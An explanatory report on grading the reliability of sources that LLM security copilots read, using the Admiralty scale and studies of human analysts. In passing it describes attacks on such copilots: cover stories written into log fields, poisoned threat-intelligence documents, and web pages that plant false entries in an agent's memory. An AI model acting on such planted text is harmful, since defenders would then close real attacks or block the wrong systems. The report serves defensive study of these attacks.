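# Grading the reliability of sources that defensive language models read

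## What a security copilot reads and why its sources need grading

A security copilot is a language model, often connected to tools, that helps analysts investigate alerts and incidents on an organisation's computer systems. Most of that work is reading log entries, threat reports, data feeds, help-desk tickets, web pages and notes from earlier investigations. Some of these texts come from people with good access to information and a long record of being right, but others come from strangers, and an attacker may have written a few. Intelligence services have long faced a similar problem, and they grade each report with one mark for the source and another for the content. The best-known scheme, the Admiralty scale, uses a letter and a digit. It is an open question whether grading can protect a language model, and the answer depends a good deal on how a copilot processes what it reads.

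### From alert to verdict

A security analyst's work starts with an alert, which a detection rule produces when network activity matches a suspicious pattern. Most alerts are harmless. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) puts the load on a large security team at tens of thousands of alerts a day, of which a negligible fraction correspond to confirmed break-ins. A first-tier analyst either closes each alert or escalates it to a more senior colleague. Escalating a harmless alert wastes someone's time, but closing a real one is much worse because it may never be reviewed again, and the attack continues.

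A copilot takes over this first pass. It receives the alert record, which holds little more than a rule name, a time, a machine and perhaps an outside address. It then searches the organisation's telemetry, the logs and measurements that the organisation collects from its own systems. In *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*, Eilertsen (2026) built a workflow that begins with fixed queries, which give an overview of the available data. The model then uses that overview to choose further queries, extracts raw evidence from the results and gives a verdict. The same model was significantly less accurate without the workflow.

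Commercial products add outside material. Microsoft says its product, Security Copilot, works in four steps. First, the user submits a prompt. Next, a preparatory stage called grounding calls on plugins, which can supply event logs, alerts, incidents, records from ticketing services such as ServiceNow, and threat-intelligence articles. The modified prompt then goes to the language model. Finally, another stage adds context to the model's response, and the user reviews the result.

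Some systems also act on their verdicts. Help Net Security's *Elastic puts AI agents to work on the SOC alert backlog* (2026) describes agents that propose actions, such as closing a false positive or cutting a machine off from the network, and submit supporting evidence. Customers choose how much freedom each agent gets, from needing an analyst's approval for every action to carrying out selected actions that analysts review afterwards. With the most freedom, an agent could change the network partly because of a sentence in a retrieved document that no person has yet read.

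Tsegai and colleagues replayed four days of recorded network activity and gave 1,247 alerts to five common designs of model-led investigation. Every design missed at least 40.4% of the alerts that belonged to an attack. The sample is narrow, since 220 of its 225 attack alerts came from two kinds of web-server scanning. The high miss rate is also not inherent to language models, because a redesign by the same team, with a separate challenger and judge, cut it to 3.1%. One of the failures bears directly on sources. When the agents' searches returned no records, four of the five designs dismissed at least 88% of the attack alerts. The agents often treated an empty result as grounds for closing the case, although it means only that one particular search found nothing.

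### One input for instructions, evidence and labels

Jia, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *AuthRank*, write the whole arrangement in one line:

y = LLM(q ⊕ C)

Here q is the user's query, C is the text the system has gathered, y is the model's output, and ⊕ joins two pieces of text end to end. The model receives all of its input as one run of text, including the operator's instructions, the alert, the log lines, a paragraph from a blog, and any label a designer has attached to that paragraph, such as "source: usually reliable".

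Other software keeps data and instructions apart. A database engine, for example, can accept a search term in a slot where it will never execute the term as a command. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models have no such slot. A model only predicts the next token (a word or fragment of a word), and methods of marking some text as "data" try to add a distinction that the model itself doesn't make. Marking can make an attack harder but can't guarantee that it will fail.

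A source grade in the prompt is more text beside the text it grades. The model may well respond to the grade, and training can presumably strengthen that response, but nothing in the mechanism forces the model to follow it. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) gives some idea of how much an instruction to be wary helps. In a simulated company network, the prompt told a triage model to treat every field of the evidence as untrusted. The model removed 90% of the false alarms it saw, but also 31–44% of the attacks, and it removed still more attacks when the attacker had written an innocent explanation into a log field.

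The alternative is to put the rule outside the model. David C relays a simple version from an online discussion between two developers: when a model processes information from some party, its privileges drop to that party's. A copilot that has just read a stranger's web page would then have no more power over the firewall than the stranger has. Ordinary program code can enforce this however the model interprets the page.

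### Retrieval ranks by resemblance

Before any of this text reaches the model, something has to choose it. Retrieval means fetching documents from a store or the web and placing them in the model's input before it answers. In the common form, a program turns the query and every stored passage into lists of numbers, arranged so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. It measures how closely each passage matches the query and passes on the best few:

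C = top-k [sim(q, d)]

The function sim scores the similarity between the query q and a document d, and k is the number of passages the system keeps. The formula doesn't include truth or authorship, so a false statement about an internet address can match an analyst's question about that address as closely as a true one.

An attacker who wants the copilot to read a planted document has to make it resemble the questions analysts are likely to ask. Jia and colleagues point out that new threats suit the attacker best, because few genuine documents about them exist yet to compete with the planted one for retrieval. They also note that an agent that searches repeatedly can compound the damage, since a planted document retrieved in an early search may steer later ones.

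*CyberThreat-Eval* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes how threat researchers at Microsoft start from one article, follow its links, and gather material from the open web, commercial feeds, and public or private knowledge bases. They assess each document for quality as well as relevance. Plain similarity search leaves out the quality assessment, whichever model reads the results. The language models tested on this work struggled to tell correct information from incorrect, but they included GPT-4o and o3-mini, which are now old, so the result is weak evidence about current systems.

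### Who can write to each source

Much of the outside material is threat intelligence: information about attackers, their methods and their infrastructure, which organisations share as reports or data feeds. *A SoK for SoCs* (Vasan, Benkraouda and colleagues, 2026) uses an imagined attack to show how organisations produce and share this intelligence. An employee opens a PDF attachment, which downloads malware. The malware contacts a server under the attacker's control, scans the internal network, breaks into a vulnerable database service and sends out gigabytes of data. Three of the victim's security tools record parts of this, and these records are called telemetry. Analysts then pick out the traces that would help others, called indicators, such as the address of the attacker's server or the hash (a kind of fingerprint) of the malicious file. They remove anything that identifies the victim,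 convert the rest into a standard format and share it. Another organisation then checks the indicators and searches its own logs for them.

Errors can enter this process without malice. Vasan and colleagues surveyed 18 practitioners, and 13 named separating malicious indicators from noisy attack data as a recurring difficulty. An infected machine also contacts update servers, advertising networks and the time service, and an analyst in a hurry can copy one of those addresses into the list. The mistake then spreads to every recipient that blocks or watches for the address.

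The sources of a typical copilot differ most in who can put words into them.

| Source | What the copilot takes from it | Who can write to it |
|---|---|---|
| Own telemetry | Logs, connection records, alerts | The organisation's sensors; attackers fill some of the fields |
| Government advisories | Warnings, indicators, countermeasures | Staff of the issuing agency and its partners |
| Vendor reports | Research on attacks and the groups behind them | Analysts at a security company |
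| Partner feeds | Indicators from a sharing group | Any member, including its automated exports |
| Open feeds | Public lists of suspect addresses, files and sites | Volunteers, companies, automated collectors and, on some feeds, anyone who signs up |
| Tickets | Earlier incidents, user complaints, analysts' remarks | Employees, analysts, and outsiders whose emails open tickets |
| Web pages | Blogs, forums, news, documentation | Anyone |
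| Stored notes | What the copilot saved from past work | The copilot and, through it, the author of anything it has read |

An organisation's own telemetry deserves the top grade for many purposes, because the sensors were there when the event took place. But sensors also record whatever the attacker sends, and the attacker partly writes the file names, command lines and web request text that end up in the log. Canale's cover stories appeared in fields like these. A log can be excellent evidence that a program ran at 03:12 and worthless evidence that the program was the routine backup named in its description field. A single grade for the whole log would not show that difference.

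Stored notes are the least familiar entry in the table. CrowdStrike (2026), a security vendor, advertises a persistent memory that its agents share across investigations, so that "what one learns, they all know". This is a believable sales claim, but shared memory would presumably spread a wrong note just as widely. ITPro's *Trust your AI agents?* reports work by the security company Forcepoint, whose researchers found that a web page or document could plant a fake supplier, support contact or security rule in an agent's memory, to resurface as fact months later. Support tickets, email footers, shared documents and PDFs with hidden text could all carry the planted material. The demonstration used a travel assistant, so it shows that the attack is possible but not how often it would work against a security product. When the note resurfaces, it looks like the copilot's own earlier finding,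 and the web page it came from may no longer be visible.

Poisoning means planting false or manipulated material where a model will read it. In a small experiment, Jia and colleagues put false claims about well-known hacking groups into a collection of threat-intelligence documents and asked five questions. Some of the planted documents linked the group Cozy Bear to China, when the correct answer was Russia. Others described the criminal group Scattered Spider as a corporate red team (testers who simulate attacks for a company). The researchers had given each document a credibility score and told the model to take account of it. The system answered four questions correctly. For the fifth, about Scattered Spider's purpose, the search returned only poisoned documents and the system gave no answer. Five questions are only enough for a proof of concept, but the failure shows a problem that better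 scores would not fix, because a grade can't promote a genuine document that the search never retrieved.

### The running case: one address, five accusations

The rest of this report uses one invented case. A company's payroll server opens an encrypted connection to 203.0.113.40, an outside address it has never contacted before. (The address comes from a range reserved for examples.) A detection rule fires, and the copilot has to decide whether to propose blocking the address.

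The copilot's searches return five texts about the address. An open feed lists it as malicious. Two blogs describe it as a server that attackers use to control infected machines. A vendor report includes it in an appendix of indicators. An old ticket from the company's help desk contains an analyst's remark that it is malicious. None of the five explains how its author knows this. The company's telemetry shows that the connection took place and roughly how much data moved, but the contents are encrypted, and the logs do not identify who runs the machine at the other end.

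If attackers control the address, every hour without a block may let salary records and bank details leak. If it belongs to a hosting provider that many firms share, a block might cut the payroll server off from a service it needs to pay people on Friday. If the company also exports its blocked addresses to partners as indicators, a wrong block gives them what looks like another report that the address is malicious.

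A hurried reader would count five sources against none and block, and a language model might well do the same. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models a web-search tool and altered the results to include a plausible wrong answer. On average, the models adopted the wrong answer in their replies 68.0% of the time. Models are supposed to use search results, so the researchers also looked at questions that the models had answered correctly without the tool. The models still adopted the false answer in 56.4% of those cases. Four stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6, adopted it about half the time on a smaller set. Labelling a result's reliability as low partly reduced adoption in every model that the team tested with the label.

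These were general-knowledge questions, such as which animal first orbited the Earth, so a model could compare the search result with what it had learned in training. It has learned nothing about the address 203.0.113.40 and has only five texts, perhaps with grades attached. The rest of this reference addresses two questions. The first is whether a model can act on source grades, giving less weight to a claim from an anonymous feed than to the same claim from a source with a good record. The second is whether designers can make it require corroboration, meaning support from a source whose information does not derive from the first, before it counts five accusations as more than one.

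## The Admiralty scale: one grade for the source, one for the claim

An Admiralty grade, such as B2, combines a letter and a digit. The letter, from A to F, grades source reliability, which is how far an officer can trust the source given its record, access and competence. The digit, from 1 to 6, grades information credibility, which is how likely a particular claim is to be true given its content and what else the officer knows. The scale is an obvious candidate for labelling what a security copilot reads because it is short and has written definitions. However, the definitions are less tidy than a two-character grade suggests, and a designer who adopts the scale will inherit their gaps.

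### The two scales

The NATO wording below comes from STANAG 2511, a January 2003 standardisation agreement on intelligence reports, which Valentina Dragos transcribed for an online research forum. The last column gives the version in *FM 2-22.3* (2006), a US Army manual on collecting intelligence from people.

| Letter | Label in STANAG 2511 | STANAG 2511 definition | *FM 2-22.3* |
|---|---|---|---|
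| A | Completely reliable | "tried and trusted source which can be depended upon with confidence" | Label is only "Reliable"; no doubt about authenticity, trustworthiness or competency |
| B | Usually reliable | Successful in the past, but with "some element of doubt in a particular case" | Minor doubt; valid information most of the time |
| C | Fairly reliable | "occasionally been used in the past"; deserves some confidence | Doubt, but some valid information in the past |
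| D | Not usually reliable | Used before and "more often than not unreliable" | Significant doubt, but some valid information in the past |
| E | Unreliable | Used before and "unworthy of any confidence" | Fails on all three counts; history of invalid information |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | "has not been used in the past" | No basis for a judgement |

| Digit | Label in STANAG 2511 | STANAG 2511 definition | *FM 2-22.3* |
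|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Confirmed by other sources | Certain to come "from another source than the already existing information" | Confirmed by independent sources, logical, and consistent with other information |
| 2 | Probably true | Independence not guaranteed, but the quantity and quality of earlier reports make it likely enough | Not confirmed; logical; consistent with other information |
| 3 | Possibly true | Too little confirmation for a better mark, but no conflict with the target's known behaviour | Not confirmed; reasonably logical; agrees with some other information |
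| 4 | Doubtful | "tends to conflict" with earlier reports or known behaviour | "Doubtfully true": possible but not logical; no other information on the subject |
| 5 | Improbable | Contradicts earlier reports, or conflicts markedly with known behaviour | Not logical; contradicted by other information |
| 6 | Truth cannot be judged | "no basis for comparison with any known behaviour pattern" | No basis for a judgement |

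The "target" is the person or organisation that the intelligence service is watching.

Some differences between the two versions would change a grade. A source that has reported three times and was right each time looks like a C under the NATO wording, because C describes a source that officers have used only occasionally. The Army wording is based on how much doubt remains, so the same source might get a B or even an A. The difference is more serious for the digit 4. A slightly odd report on a subject that nobody has reported on before fits the Army's 4, since there is no other information. NATO's 4 requires a conflict with something already known, so the same report would get a 6. A recipient who sees only "4" can't tell whether the sender had evidence against the claim or no evidence at all.

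### How an officer chooses the letter and the digit

Under *FM 2-22.3*, the officer must first base a source's letter grade on its previous reporting, and must write F if there isn't any. The officer then considers whether the source is who it appears to be, honest, and competent to understand what it saw. A ratification draft of NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Intelligence Procedures* adds access, meaning whether the source was in a position to know. A dock worker with a perfect record on ship movements has no special access to the admiral's plans. Neither document's table can record that difference, because each gives a source a single letter covering all subjects.

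The NATO draft also replaces "source" with "collection capability", which covers machines as well as people. Evaluators grade a sensor partly on how accurate that type of sensor is known to be. This suits telemetry quite well, except for log fields that attackers fill in, because the attacker is then the source and the sensor only copies the text.

For the digit, the officer puts the source aside and compares the claim with what is already on file. The NATO definitions don't prescribe an order of questions, but they imply roughly this one:

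1. Is there anything to compare the claim with? If not, it gets a 6.
2. Does the claim conflict with earlier reports or known behaviour? A tendency to conflict makes it a 4, and a flat contradiction or a marked conflict makes it a 5.
3. If it agrees with earlier information, is the officer certain that the earlier information came from a different source? If so, it gets a 1.
4. If the officer isn't certain, are the earlier reports numerous and good enough to make the claim likely? If so, it gets a 2, and otherwise a 3.

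The grade for the accusations against the payroll server's outside address, 203.0.113.40, depends heavily on the last two questions. Nothing contradicts the five accusations, but their authors don't say how they know, so nobody can be certain that any two have different origins. That rules out a 1. A careful officer would then settle on 3. A hurried officer could defend a 2, because the definition of 2 allows the number of earlier reports to count even when nobody can guarantee that they are independent. But that is when the number means least, since all five may be copies of one mistake.

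Officers are supposed to choose the two marks separately because, according to the NATO draft, neither should influence the other. If an officer gives a claim a poor digit because its source has a bad reputation, the reader sees a poor letter and a poor digit, takes them for two separate warnings, and counts the source's reputation twice. Officers would also be reasoning in a circle if they marked claims as true because the source had a good letter, since a source earns that letter when its claims turn out to be true.

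The rule has a drawback, because a source's record is evidence about its next claim. If a source has been right nine times in ten and the officer knows nothing else about the subject, its next claim is probably true. STANAG 2511 nevertheless includes B6 among its examples, where a usually reliable source makes a claim whose truth the officer can't judge. Only the letter reflects the source's record, so the reader has to consider the letter and the digit together.

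### Four grades applied to the same address

**A5.** A national cyber-security agency with an excellent record lists 203.0.113.40 as an attacker's server. A company then finds that its payroll supplier's contract names the address as the supplier's backup server. The agency keeps its A and the claim gets a 5. A reader should suspect a typing error, an out-of-date list, or perhaps a message forged in the agency's name. Averaging the marks into, say, a C3 would hide the useful fact that a good source has made a claim that looks wrong.

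**E1.** A forum user who has repeatedly made false accusations names the same address. Investigators who have never seen the forum examine the machine and find the attackers' software on it. The user's claim now deserves a 1, but the user's own grade stays at E. The company can block the address based on the investigators' findings, but it should give the user's next accusation hardly any more weight than before.

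**B2** is the other example in STANAG 2511. A security vendor with a good but imperfect record reports the address, and the report fits a fair amount of other material, some of which may come from the vendor itself. The claim is probably true but not confirmed.

**F6.** A blog that appeared yesterday lists an address as malicious. The officer has no record of the blog's past accuracy, and nobody has any other information about the address. The post may be the first public warning of a real attack, or it may be spam.

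F and 6 mean that the officer could not judge the source or the claim, but they are easily taken for the worst marks because they come last in their columns. *FM 2-22.3* notes that an F doesn't necessarily mean that the source can't be trusted, or a 6 that the information is false. The lowest marks that express a judgement are E and 5. Software that sorts letters alphabetically and digits by size will put F6 below E5, and so rank an unknown source below one judged unreliable whose claim the evidence contradicts. The alert-handling agents made the same kind of mistake when they took an empty search result as grounds for closing a case.

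Ranking F well above E creates a different problem on the open internet, because a source graded E can open a new account and start again at F. Intelligence officers presumably faced this less often, since it is harder for an agent to take on a new identity than for a blogger to register a new domain.

### From naval intelligence to NATO doctrine

The scale is named after the British Admiralty, the department that ran the Royal Navy. The usual account dates it to 1939, when the Director of Naval Intelligence needed a quick way to mark the many reports arriving from ships, agents and allied services. *The Naval Memoirs of Admiral J.H. Godfrey* devotes a volume to the Naval Intelligence Division under his direction from 1939 to 1942. This supports the office and date in the story but doesn't establish who devised the scale or whether an earlier version existed, so the story would get about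 a 3 on the scale's own grades for claims.

The later history is more certain. The US Army was using the scale in field exercises by 1968, and an older Army manual, FM 30-5, already stated that the letter and the number were independent of each other. NATO's agreement followed in 2003 and the Army's manual in 2006. A commercial standards catalogue lists NATO's *STANAG 2511* as withdrawn on 23 July 2013, but such a withdrawal can mean that another document has taken over the content. The NATO draft, which must date from 2014 or later because it cites a glossary from that year, still has the six letters and six digits. It also states that analysts don't always need to write the rating down, but should still do the evaluation mentally.

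The drafters did make one important change. The digit 1 no longer means "Confirmed by other sources". It means "Completely credible".

### Where the definitions give out

Under the old wording, a 1 means that a second source supports the claim, while digits 2 to 5 rate roughly how likely a claim is to be true. A true claim that only one person could have witnessed can therefore never get a 1, and a false claim can get one within the rules if the same decoy fooled two independent observers. The newer wording, "completely credible", makes 1 a rating of likelihood too, at least in its label, but it also removes the only part of the grade that required an officer to ask about independent origin. For a copilot facing five copied accusations, the older wording is more useful despite its inconsistency.

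The definitions also overlap. If two independent agents report that a target has done something wholly out of character, the second report qualifies for a 1 because it has a separate origin, and for a 5 because it conflicts markedly with known behaviour. STANAG 2511 has no rule for choosing between them. The stress on known behaviour patterns also counts against surprising reports that are true, and reports of new attack techniques are usually surprising. Grades can depend on the order in which reports arrive. The first of two independent reports of the same claim may get a 6 and the second a 1, and the first keeps its 6 until somebody grades it again.

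None of the steps has an agreed probability. "Usually reliable" might describe a source that is right 60% of the time or one that is right 95% of the time. The NATO wording of D comes closest to setting a threshold, since "more often than not unreliable" implies a source that is wrong more than half the time. The words attached to the digits are also vague. In one study, officers placed "probable" anywhere between 0.10 and 0.99. Without numbers, there is no principled way to calculate how much a B3 should change an officer's mind.

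The scale also has no rule for comparing a B3 with a C2. It gives a clear order only when one grade is at least as good as the other on both marks, so B2 beats C3, and A1 beats everything. The 11 grades that contain an F or a 6 have no place in the order. The other 25 grades make 300 possible pairs, and in 100 of those one grade has the better letter and the other has the better digit, so the scale can't rank a third of the pairs. A human reader can look at the reports behind two grades that the scale can't rank and decide case by case, but a program that has to pick three documents out of forty needs a rule, which the programmer will have to invent.

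### A reconstruction in dynamic logic

Icard (2024), in *A Dynamic Logic for Information Evaluation in Intelligence*, proposes a rule for combining the two grades. It starts from the digit and uses the letter to adjust it up or down, which places every report on a single credibility scale. Icard starts from the digit because experiments suggest that officers already treat the letter as an adjustment to it.

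The system begins with possible states of the world, which the officer ranks from most to least plausible. Each state settles whether the message is true and whether various pieces of background evidence are true. For the digits 1 to 5, the logic takes the states in which some piece of evidence e holds and peels them off in layers:

degreeⁿ = Max( ‖e‖ \ (degree¹ ∪ … ∪ degreeⁿ⁻¹) )

Here ‖e‖ is the set of states in which the evidence is true, the backslash removes the layers already taken, and Max selects the most plausible of the remaining states. The first layer corresponds to digit 1, the next to digit 2, and so on. Digit 6 is for states in which every piece of evidence is false, so the officer has no basis for a judgement. Icard points out that a 4 given for lack of other information would be indistinguishable from a 6, and so reads 4 as weak plausibility given the evidence that exists.

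Icard's example is a message from a source in a hostile country: "My country is building 8 nuclear submarines". The officer has two possible pieces of evidence, a delivery of eight submarine hulls and a decision to buy new reactors. If both are true, the message gets a 1. If only the delivery is true, it gets a 2. If only the decision is true, it gets a 3, which means the message and its denial are equally plausible. If neither is true, the officer can't judge.

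The letter then shifts the digit:

new digit = Cut(old digit − k)

The shift k is 3 for A, 2 for B, 1 for C, 0 for F, −1 for D and −2 for E. Cut keeps the result between 1 and 5. States in which the message is false move the opposite way. If the old digit was 6, there is nothing to shift, and the result depends on the source's reliability alone. Applying the shifts to the other digits gives these results:

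| Letter | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| F | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| D | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| E | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Every grade now has a place, and F is neutral, as it should be. B3 and C2 tie at 1. The method deliberately uses ranks instead of probabilities, since Icard notes that officers disagree about numbers as much as about words.

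Some of the results should worry a defender. A doubtful claim from a completely reliable source, A4, rises to 1, the same as A1. The digit was meant to count for more than the letter, but an A removes nearly every difference between claims, so an attacker who took over a trusted feed could make doubtful claims score as well as confirmed ones. A5 ends at 2 and E1 at 3, so the trusted agency's contradicted claim outranks the forum user's confirmed one, even though the company should act on the confirmed claim.

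Icard would probably not see the second result as a fault. An accompanying ranking of message types puts an honest source's false message above a dishonest source's true one, because the honest source did not mean to deceive. That may be a reasonable way to rank overall quality, but whether a copilot should block an address depends on whether the accusation is true. Icard checks the system against officers' grading and against this ranking, but neither check shows whether the top-ranked reports prove correct.

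A combining rule like this is compatible with the doctrine of separate marks as long as officers assign the letter and the digit independently and a program merges them afterwards. If officers have already let the letter influence the digit, the shift counts the source's reliability twice.

The logic also drops the idea of independent origin. In the submarine example, the message is graded 1 because two circumstances fit it, although no second source reported the submarines. The formal language has symbols for messages, evidence, digits and letters, but it cannot express that two pieces of evidence came from the same source. The officer would calculate the same grade even if one informant had supplied the stories about both the hulls and the reactors.

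## How human analysts use the grades: the experiments

Trained people are the obvious comparison for a language model tested on Admiralty grades. Researchers have studied American officers since the 1960s and Canadian and British analysts more recently. Some experiments looked at how people assign grades to reports, and others at what people believe when they read a grade someone else assigned. A copilot will mostly read grades rather than assign them, but it can't interpret them well if they carry little information.

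### Assigning grades

Baker, McKendry and Mace (1968) collected the grades on short field reports during a US Army exercise. Fewer than half of the reports had a grade. Samet (1975), in *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*, writes that 87% of the grades they collected were one of the six matched pairs (A1, B2, C3, D4, E5 or F6), and that 74% were B2.

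With that many B2s, the grade is of little use for sorting reports. The B2s alone don't prove that the two marks were related, because officers could have given almost everything a B and, separately, almost everything a 2. The A1s, which made up another 6% of reports, are better evidence. If the marks were unrelated and B2 still came to 74%, B and 2 would each appear on about 86% of reports. That would leave at most 14% for A and 14% for 1, so A1 would make up at most about 2%.

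The letter and digit can be related without breaking the rule that neither should influence the other. Good sources are right more often, so careful, separate grading would also tend to pair high letters with high digits. An officer breaks the rule by using the letter to choose the digit. Some evidence of this comes from Miron, Patten and Halpin (1978), which *The effect of source reliability and information credibility on judgments* (Kelly, Budescu and colleagues, 2025) cites for the finding that graders may use the letter as a cue for the digit but not the reverse.

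Baker and Mace then compared the grades of officers on an intelligence course with an official answer, the "school solution". The officers' letters differed from it about 15% of the time and their digits 49% of the time. The researchers also tried a flow diagram that used a series of simple questions to lead officers to a grade, but it brought no improvement. A checklist in a copilot's prompt might work better than one given to officers, but this result is a reason to test it first.

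### What a grade means to 37 captains

Samet's own experiment studied how people read grades. The participants, 37 US Army captains near the end of a military intelligence career course, did the main tasks twice, two weeks apart, with the Army manual's definitions at hand. The manual called the digit "accuracy", but its labels were nearly the same as NATO's.

In one task, each captain imagined a report that his camp would be attacked the next day, and estimated the probability of the attack for each of the 25 grades without an F or a 6. These are the averages:

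| Digit | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 |

The digit counted for about twice as much as the letter. One step down in the digit lowered the probability by roughly 0.15, and one step down in the letter lowered it by 0.07. Icard's rule for merging the two marks ties A4 with A1 and ranks A5 above E1, but the captains put A4 far below A1 and gave E1 twice the probability of A5. Both of the captains' judgements are safer for a defender who has to decide whether an accusation is true.

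The captains still seem to have marked E1 down too much. When Samet showed them the digit 1 with no letter, their average estimate was 0.93, and with an E beside it the average fell to 0.75. But 1 meant "confirmed by other sources". If other sources have established that an attack is coming, it hardly becomes less likely because a bad source predicted it too. The captains didn't know how good the confirming sources were, which could justify a small discount, but hardly one of 0.18.

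The captains also disagreed a lot, which the averages don't show. Their answers for C alone ranged from 0.40 to 0.80, as did their answers for 3 alone. "Not usually reliable" meant 0.15 to one captain and 0.70 to another. For the 25 combined grades, the gap between the lowest and highest answer averaged 0.45.

In the payroll case, suppose an officer treats the accusations as coming from a fairly reliable source. A careful officer would grade them C3, which the captains read as 0.60 on average, and a hurried one might write C2, which they read as 0.74. If the company blocks addresses at 0.70, the choice between a 2 and a 3 determines whether it blocks this one, and officers departed from the school solution on that digit about half the time.

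### Agreement on order

Agreement between raters looks much higher in Samet's figure than in those ranges. He ranked each captain's 25 probabilities from highest to lowest and compared the rankings of every pair of captains. The average rank correlation was 0.89, where 1 means identical order.

Some of that agreement results from the scale itself, because anyone who accepts that A is better than B and 1 is better than 2 will put most of the grades in much the same order. Even if one captain sorted by letter first and another by digit first, their rankings would have a correlation of 0.38. The response sheet also set the grades out in a five-by-five grid, which made it easy to keep them in order. And Samet had already excluded 12 of the 49 officers who attended both sessions because some of their answers were incoherent. The correlation of 0.89 therefore shows that the remaining captains understood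 the order of the labels and weighed the two marks in broadly similar ways, but it doesn't show whether they would act at the same point.

A harder task used only the 100 pairs that the scale does not rank, because one grade has the better letter and the other the better digit. One report said that the enemy would attack camp X, the other said camp Y, and the captain had to choose between them. The captains chose the report with the better digit 72.1% of the time in the first session and 78.0% in the second. Only one captain chose the report with the better letter on most pairs in both sessions.

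In this task, captains who relied heavily on the digit in the first session tended to do so again in a later one, with a correlation of 0.74. Their answers were less consistent across tasks. A captain who picks an A3 report over a C1 report should also give A3 the higher probability. According to Kelly and colleagues, who describe this comparison of Samet's data, the answers conflicted or were ambiguous in a third of cases, and the vast majority of participants were inconsistent at least some of the time.

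### Did the captains treat the marks as separate?

Samet tested this by asking captains to imagine that a computer fault had deleted one of the two marks. They might see a B, for example, and estimate the probability that the missing digit was a 4. Ten of the 37 captains gave every digit the same probability whatever the letter, and every letter the same probability whatever the digit. Samet counts these ten as following the manual. The other 27 expected the marks to match, so when they saw a C, they rated 3 the most likely digit.

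The 27 may not have made a mistake. The manual tells an officer to choose each mark separately, but the marks can still go together across many reports. The 27 had also described quite accurately what Baker, McKendry and Mace found in the field. A later questionnaire is better evidence on the rule itself, since 24 of the 37 said they couldn't make the two judgements independently.

In the same task, when the 27 captains saw an F, they thought 6 the most likely digit, followed by 5, 4, 3, 2 and finally 1. One would expect that pattern for a source worse than E, not for an unknown one. Perhaps the captains expected graders to be cautious about unfamiliar sources, but the pattern looks like the same mistake that sorting software makes when it puts F below E.

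Samet left F and 6 out of the probability tasks because he thought no number could be assigned to them. Kelly and colleagues also left them out. Neither experiment therefore measured how much a trained reader would believe an F6 blog post. This gap matters because a copilot that searches the open web will retrieve many such posts.

### When a good source makes a doubtful claim

Kelly and colleagues tested 74 intelligence analysts, 52 Canadian and 22 British, and then 175 members of the public. Participants saw grades without any report attached. They used a slider from 0 to 100 to rate how accurate, informative and trustworthy information with each grade would be, and how likely they would be to use it. Each grade combined A, C or E with 1, 3 or 5, so the letter and number matched in some grades (A1), differed widely in others (A5 and E1) and differed moderately in the rest (such as A3).

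The analysts' answers depended on whether they were asked about accuracy or trustworthiness. When asked how accurate the information was, they rated E1 slightly above A5 but showed no clear preference between A3 and C1 or between C5 and E3. When asked how trustworthy it was, they preferred the better source in all three pairs. The public gave similar answers, but showed no clear preference on accuracy and clearly preferred the better source on trustworthiness in only two of the three pairs. For all four extreme grades, people's accuracy ratings predicted whether they would use the information.

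These analysts gave the digit much less extra weight than Samet's captains had. One possible reason is that NATO's newer label for 1, "Completely credible", is vaguer than the one the captains used. That can't be the whole explanation, because the captains put about as much weight on the steps from 2 down to 5 as on the step from 1 to 2. Kelly and colleagues suggest another reason, which is that Samet gave his participants a plausible message about an attack, while theirs saw only the grade. If a concrete message draws attention to the claim, the wording of a copilot's prompt could presumably shift the balance between source and claim too, and asking "is this trustworthy?" may produce a different verdict from asking "is this true?".

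The researchers measured consistency by asking for most of the ratings twice in one sitting and scoring the gap between the two answers. An earlier experiment by Mandel, Irwin and colleagues (2023) had found that analysts were less consistent when the letter and digit clashed, but that result depended on how the team scored the gap. Their formula gave lower error to answers near the ends of the slider, which is where people put A1 and E5, two grades whose letter and digit agree.

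Kelly and colleagues used a formula with a mild bias in the opposite direction, and the effect disappeared. Their analysts were least consistent on grades that agreed and most consistent on those in between. When they rescored the earlier data, from 57 people, the average error was 0.30 for grades that agreed, 0.23 for grades that clashed outright and 0.20 for those in between. They also compared C3, A5 and E1, which should all be rated near the middle, so neither formula is biased towards any of them. C3 had the lowest error, but the difference was statistically significant only against E1, not against A5. It is still unclear whether clashing grades make people less consistent. Anyone who runs the same test on a language model should report the raw answers, because the choice of formula can reverse the result.

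### Proposals for reform

Samet wanted to replace the two marks with one number, the probability that the report is true. The person handling the report would estimate it by taking everything into account, including the source's record, any confirming or conflicting reports, and the time and place. Recipients would see 0.70 instead of B3. People understand a number in much the same way across languages, and a program can calculate with it. A number also allows finer distinctions than a five-step scale. A clear test of the numbers' accuracy is whether about 70% of the reports marked 0.70 turn out to be true.

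He would still have kept a running record of how often each source was right, possibly with separate figures for different subjects to account for the dock worker's lack of access to the admiral's plans. An officer who knew only who sent a report would use the source's record as the probability.

The captains were less sure about this. Of the 37, 21 favoured a single scale and 16 opposed it. Only 11 wanted numbers alone, while 18 wanted numbers with words beside them. Most of the captains blamed the problems on officers misusing the scales rather than on the scales themselves.

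Other proposals would keep the marks but change the procedure. Irwin and Mandel (2019) wrote questions for analysts to ask themselves routinely when they evaluate information. In 2024 they suggested that agencies could collect judgements from many people and combine them. Averaging would reduce the scatter that Samet found, but it would not correct an error that most graders share, such as treating F as the worst mark.

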